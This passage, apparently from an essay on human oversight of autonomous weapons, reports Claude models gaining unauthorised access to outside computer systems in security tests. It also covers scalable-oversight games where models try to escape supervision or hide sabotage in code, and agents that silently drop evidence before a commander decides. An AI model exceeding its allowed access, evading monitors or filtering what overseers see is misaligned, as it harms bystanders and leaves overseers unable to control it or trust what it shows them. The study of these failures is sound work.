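Their view of reflexes also helps with the old American argument against "control". They count it as a real decision when a supervisor sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button without thinking. The operator in the American example, who fires by reflex whenever a computer recommends it, acts just as fast, but he has seen only the recommendation, while the supervisor has seen the danger itself. The operator's main failing is that he doesn't know the situation, and more time would help him only if he used it to find out what was happening.

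The table scores each UN term by what its sponsors have said it requires. "Partly" means that a term covers only some cases, or implies the condition without stating it.

| Term | Causal power | Knowledge | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement (United States) | Partly: stopping an attack only if feasible | Partly: expected effects | No | No |
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Yes | Yes | Partly: action at the right time | No |
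| Human involvement (United Kingdom) | Partly: measures that put judgements into effect | Partly: expected harm and military advantage | No | No |
| Human control in forms each state chooses (Russia) | State decides | State decides | State decides | State decides |
| Human control that includes judgement (China) | Partly: built-in shutdown "as needed" | Partly: implied by judgement | No | No |
| Good faith human judgement and care (United States, March 2026) | No | Partly: information available at the time | No | Yes |
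| Control and human judgement (adopted) | Yes, if limits set beforehand count | Partly: implied by judgement | No | No |

As expected, "meaningful human control" scores best, since Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms. Only the American phrase of March 2026 mentions intentions. Good faith does not enable a person to stop a drone, but a phrase that combined good faith with control would have covered more of the four conditions than the one the group adopted.

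Intentions matter even if nobody is malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness, two duties that can conflict. A commander who has orders to destroy every radar by evening and must also call off doubtful strikes has the same difficulty. Accountability can make this difficulty worse. An overseer who has to write a report each time she overrules the software may let an error pass because she cannot easily explain her suspicion.

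The terms are weakest on self-control, which depends heavily on how armed forces organise the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or to concentrate on borderline cases. Marking tests is very different from approving air strikes, but an officer with a long list of targets has a similar task, and the adopted phrase would not limit how many targets her commander could give her.

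Civilian law is more specific. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power, knowledge and self-control but contain very little on intentions. The Act does not apply to military systems. It also qualifies these duties "as appropriate and proportionate", so the vagueness that diplomats complained about in Geneva also appears in civilian law. Sterz and colleagues defend their own use of "sufficient" by arguing that different situations need different amounts of knowledge and power, and the United States defends "appropriate" in the same way.

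### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and humanitarian organisations still use the term "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement published on the third day of the Review Conference, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve such control. Engineers who want to build a weapon that allows it need to know what it requires of the machine. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

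Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to run into the street and help an injured man, yet be unable to do it because the process that governs the person's behaviour does not respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a single mind to people and machines acting together.

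Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. One example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures rather than the animals, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

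The munitions in the radar mission fail this test. They would have attacked the radar whether or not a school stood beside it, so their behaviour did not respond to the commander's reason for sparing the school. No-strike zones would have made them avoid schools marked on the map, but not the barn where children were having lessons.

Tracking resembles the Irish and Norwegian position that a person's judgement must be able to take effect when circumstances change. But Norway wanted people to reassess the attack, whereas tracking does not always need a new human decision. A weapon that aborts an attack by itself, as Finland described, can satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody is watching.

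Designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could meet the condition on a road where cyclists have a separate lane. Similarly, a military could send a drone only over empty desert, which governments would call indirect control. On this account, limits on area and targets are a legitimate form of control as long as they keep the weapon out of situations it cannot handle.

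Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She does not have to be able to act at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, the commander's responsibility may trace back to the launch at six, even though she could do nothing at half past ten.

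One person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody meets the condition. A clause that requires "the chain of command" to understand a system could fail to prevent this problem, because different people in the chain could each understand only a part.

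Pakistan's position is closest to tracing because Pakistan wanted properties such as predictability and explainability to link control with accountability. The United States insists on a responsible chain of command but not on understanding itself. Such a chain can make someone answerable for an attack without ensuring that they knew what the weapon would do.

Scholars have also argued about timing, much as governments have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Asaro's view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, which Sri Lanka's delegate would probably accept. They also cite the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that proper targeting procedures before launch can be enough, a view close to Israel's. They agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be near the attack in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because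 a commander may have to judge a weapon's accuracy, the presence of civilians, the risk of tampering and much else before launch.

Under the theory, if a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what she wants, the attack is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, though campaigners may dislike it. The commander would be clearly culpable, but her control would not have protected the victims, so states would still need rules on what people may do with such control.

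### Overseers weaker than the machine

An overseer who has causal power, good intentions and plenty of time may still fail because the system is better at the task than she is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the search for methods that let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In another, self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work. Both rely on the hope that people can recognise a mistake when it is shown to them, even if they could not have found it themselves.

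In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well such supervision works. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise and a "Houdini" tries to escape supervision. They matched many models against one another and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess, for both roles. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger side should win ten contests out of eleven.

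| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

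These percentages are estimates from fitted curves, and they already assume the best use of a technique called nested oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the Guard, so that it beats an equally able Houdini ten times out of eleven, and the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. The formula that Engels and colleagues use then gives these results:

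| Number of checks | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Intermediate overseers help a good deal in this example, but beyond four checks the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit.

The games are simple, the models only role-played deception, as their prompts instructed, and AI has advanced a great deal since early 2025. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any current system, and even weaker evidence about weapons. The differences between games are more useful than the percentages. In Debate, better models were better judges, but being a better model gave a debater almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should choose forms of oversight that give the overseer an advantage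 from the start. For an officer, that might mean using a recent photograph to check whether there is a school within 200 metres of a target, instead of assessing a whole strike plan.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak language models could judge stronger ones under some conditions, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

The Geneva drafts and the General Assembly's resolutions do not provide for an overseer who understands less than the machine. The drafts' clauses on automation bias come closest, because they address the risk that people trust a system too much, but they imply that people would judge better if they trusted it less. If the system is usually right and its user cannot tell when it is wrong, more distrust would mainly lead her to reject good advice. Singapore's remarks on air defence concerned a crew that is slower than the machine but may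 understand the situation just as well. China's list of unacceptable features includes a weapon that learns abilities beyond human expectations, but China did not propose a way to supervise one. The clearest official warning came from the British AI Security Institute, which told the prime minister that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it.

It is also unclear whether nested oversight, such as a trusted AI model watching a targeting system and blocking suspicious strikes, would count as "control" in the adopted phrase. It probably would on the American view, since automated controls can put human judgements into effect. Pakistan would presumably ask who had set the model's criteria and whether a person could still change them.

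### When software decides what the commander sees

Scalable oversight assumes that the overseer at least sees the work she is judging. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents can take over the important decisions before a commander sees anything. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic focuses on agents based on large language models that combine data from drones, satellites, intercepted calls and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield.

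In older systems, programmers decided in advance what would trigger an alert and when the software required a person's input. An agent can make these choices as it works. If a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, the agent decides which cameras to check, whether to send another drone, which of two conflicting reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence to answer. It may also divide an order into smaller goals, reprioritize them as the situation changes, and use its memory of earlier missions. Davidovic describes this as a transfer of initiative and interpretation from people to software.

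Suppose such an agent finds a two-day-old report of children in a building, rates it as unreliable and leaves it out. The commander carefully studies the remaining evidence, which points to a weapons store, and approves the strike. She was in the loop, and her judgement was reasonable given what she saw, but the agent had already made the most important decision when it omitted the report.

Davidovic proposes a minimum standard, which is that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why an attack turned out as it did. She defends her conclusion against three objections:

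| Objection | Davidovic's reply |
|---|---|
| People exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent | The agent reinterprets their intentions so often that these may no longer explain the outcome |
| People can monitor the agent as it works | There is too much to follow in real time, so they would need another agent, which would also interpret |
| A person makes the final decision | She decides on evidence that the agent has selected |

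She supports the last reply by comparing the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

The comparison is persuasive about cause, but it does not show that the commander's final decision contributes nothing. A careful prosecutor asks whether the suspect has an alibi, and a careful commander can ask what the software left out. A commander who can inspect the discarded reports, and has time to do so, may still contribute to the decision. Commanders have always depended on staff to decide which reports to pass on, but a staff officer exercises human judgement and can answer for an omission, while a software agent cannot be held to account. A signature is therefore poor evidence of human judgement if software has replaced the staff and nobody can inspect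 what it discarded.

It is also uncertain how common such agents are. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system from the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its centre. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to support operations "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns governments against relying on human judgement where it has become a formality. The UN texts give governments little help with this, because the Geneva definition excludes software that only prepares decisions.

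### Logs, safety cases and outside review

If the strike on the building kills children, investigators will want to know why the agent left out the report. AI developers keep logs of what their systems do, write safety cases, and sometimes let outsiders review the results, all of which could help answer such questions.

A log is useful only if somebody finds the relevant entry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access.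 Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

The fourth incident had been on record for months before an outside request led anyone to notice it. Armed forces would face the same problem even if they kept complete logs of their autonomous weapons. The Geneva text no longer refers to traceability or the investigation of incidents, so it does little to ensure that the logs exist or that someone reads them.

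A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes a similar approach. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This layout lets a critic who rejects one claim see which conclusions depend on it. The nearest military practice is the legal review of a new weapon, but Additional Protocol I does not oblige states to publish the result.

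In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have learned how much the conclusion depended on those limits. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

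The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the published criticism suggests that the veto did not make the reviewers timid. But reviewers who need the company's permission to publish cannot guarantee that the public will hear about the worst findings.

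By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Armed forces would have even stronger reasons for secrecy, but the arrangement shows that outsiders can publish conclusions about material they are not allowed to reveal.

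| Practice | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A person with a duty to prevent harm, whom a court can punish | A general picture of how the system behaves |
| Logs | A record of what the system did | Someone who reads it and acts on it |
| Safety case | Reasons that others can test before the system is used | Independence from those who want to use it |
| Outside review | A judgement from people without command over the system | Power to demand evidence or impose a penalty |

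An officer who answers for her orders and her subordinates' conduct has a personal reason to be careful, and the authority to cancel an attack. A military court can summon witnesses, demand documents and send someone to prison. METR cannot withdraw a model or punish the people who released it, and it depends on an agreement with the company it reviews.

But a court usually acts after people have died, and it needs a culprit. A safety case can expose a defect before the first attack, even if nobody has done anything wrong. If a drone mistakes buses for rocket launchers in fog, a reviewer may notice that no one tested it in fog and recommend that the army not fly it in those conditions. That would protect children on a bus better than convicting an officer who did not know about the defect.

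The technical practices can also make command responsibility easier to enforce by helping to prove what an officer knew. A log could show that the system displayed a fog warning at 5:50 and that the commander dismissed it before she launched.
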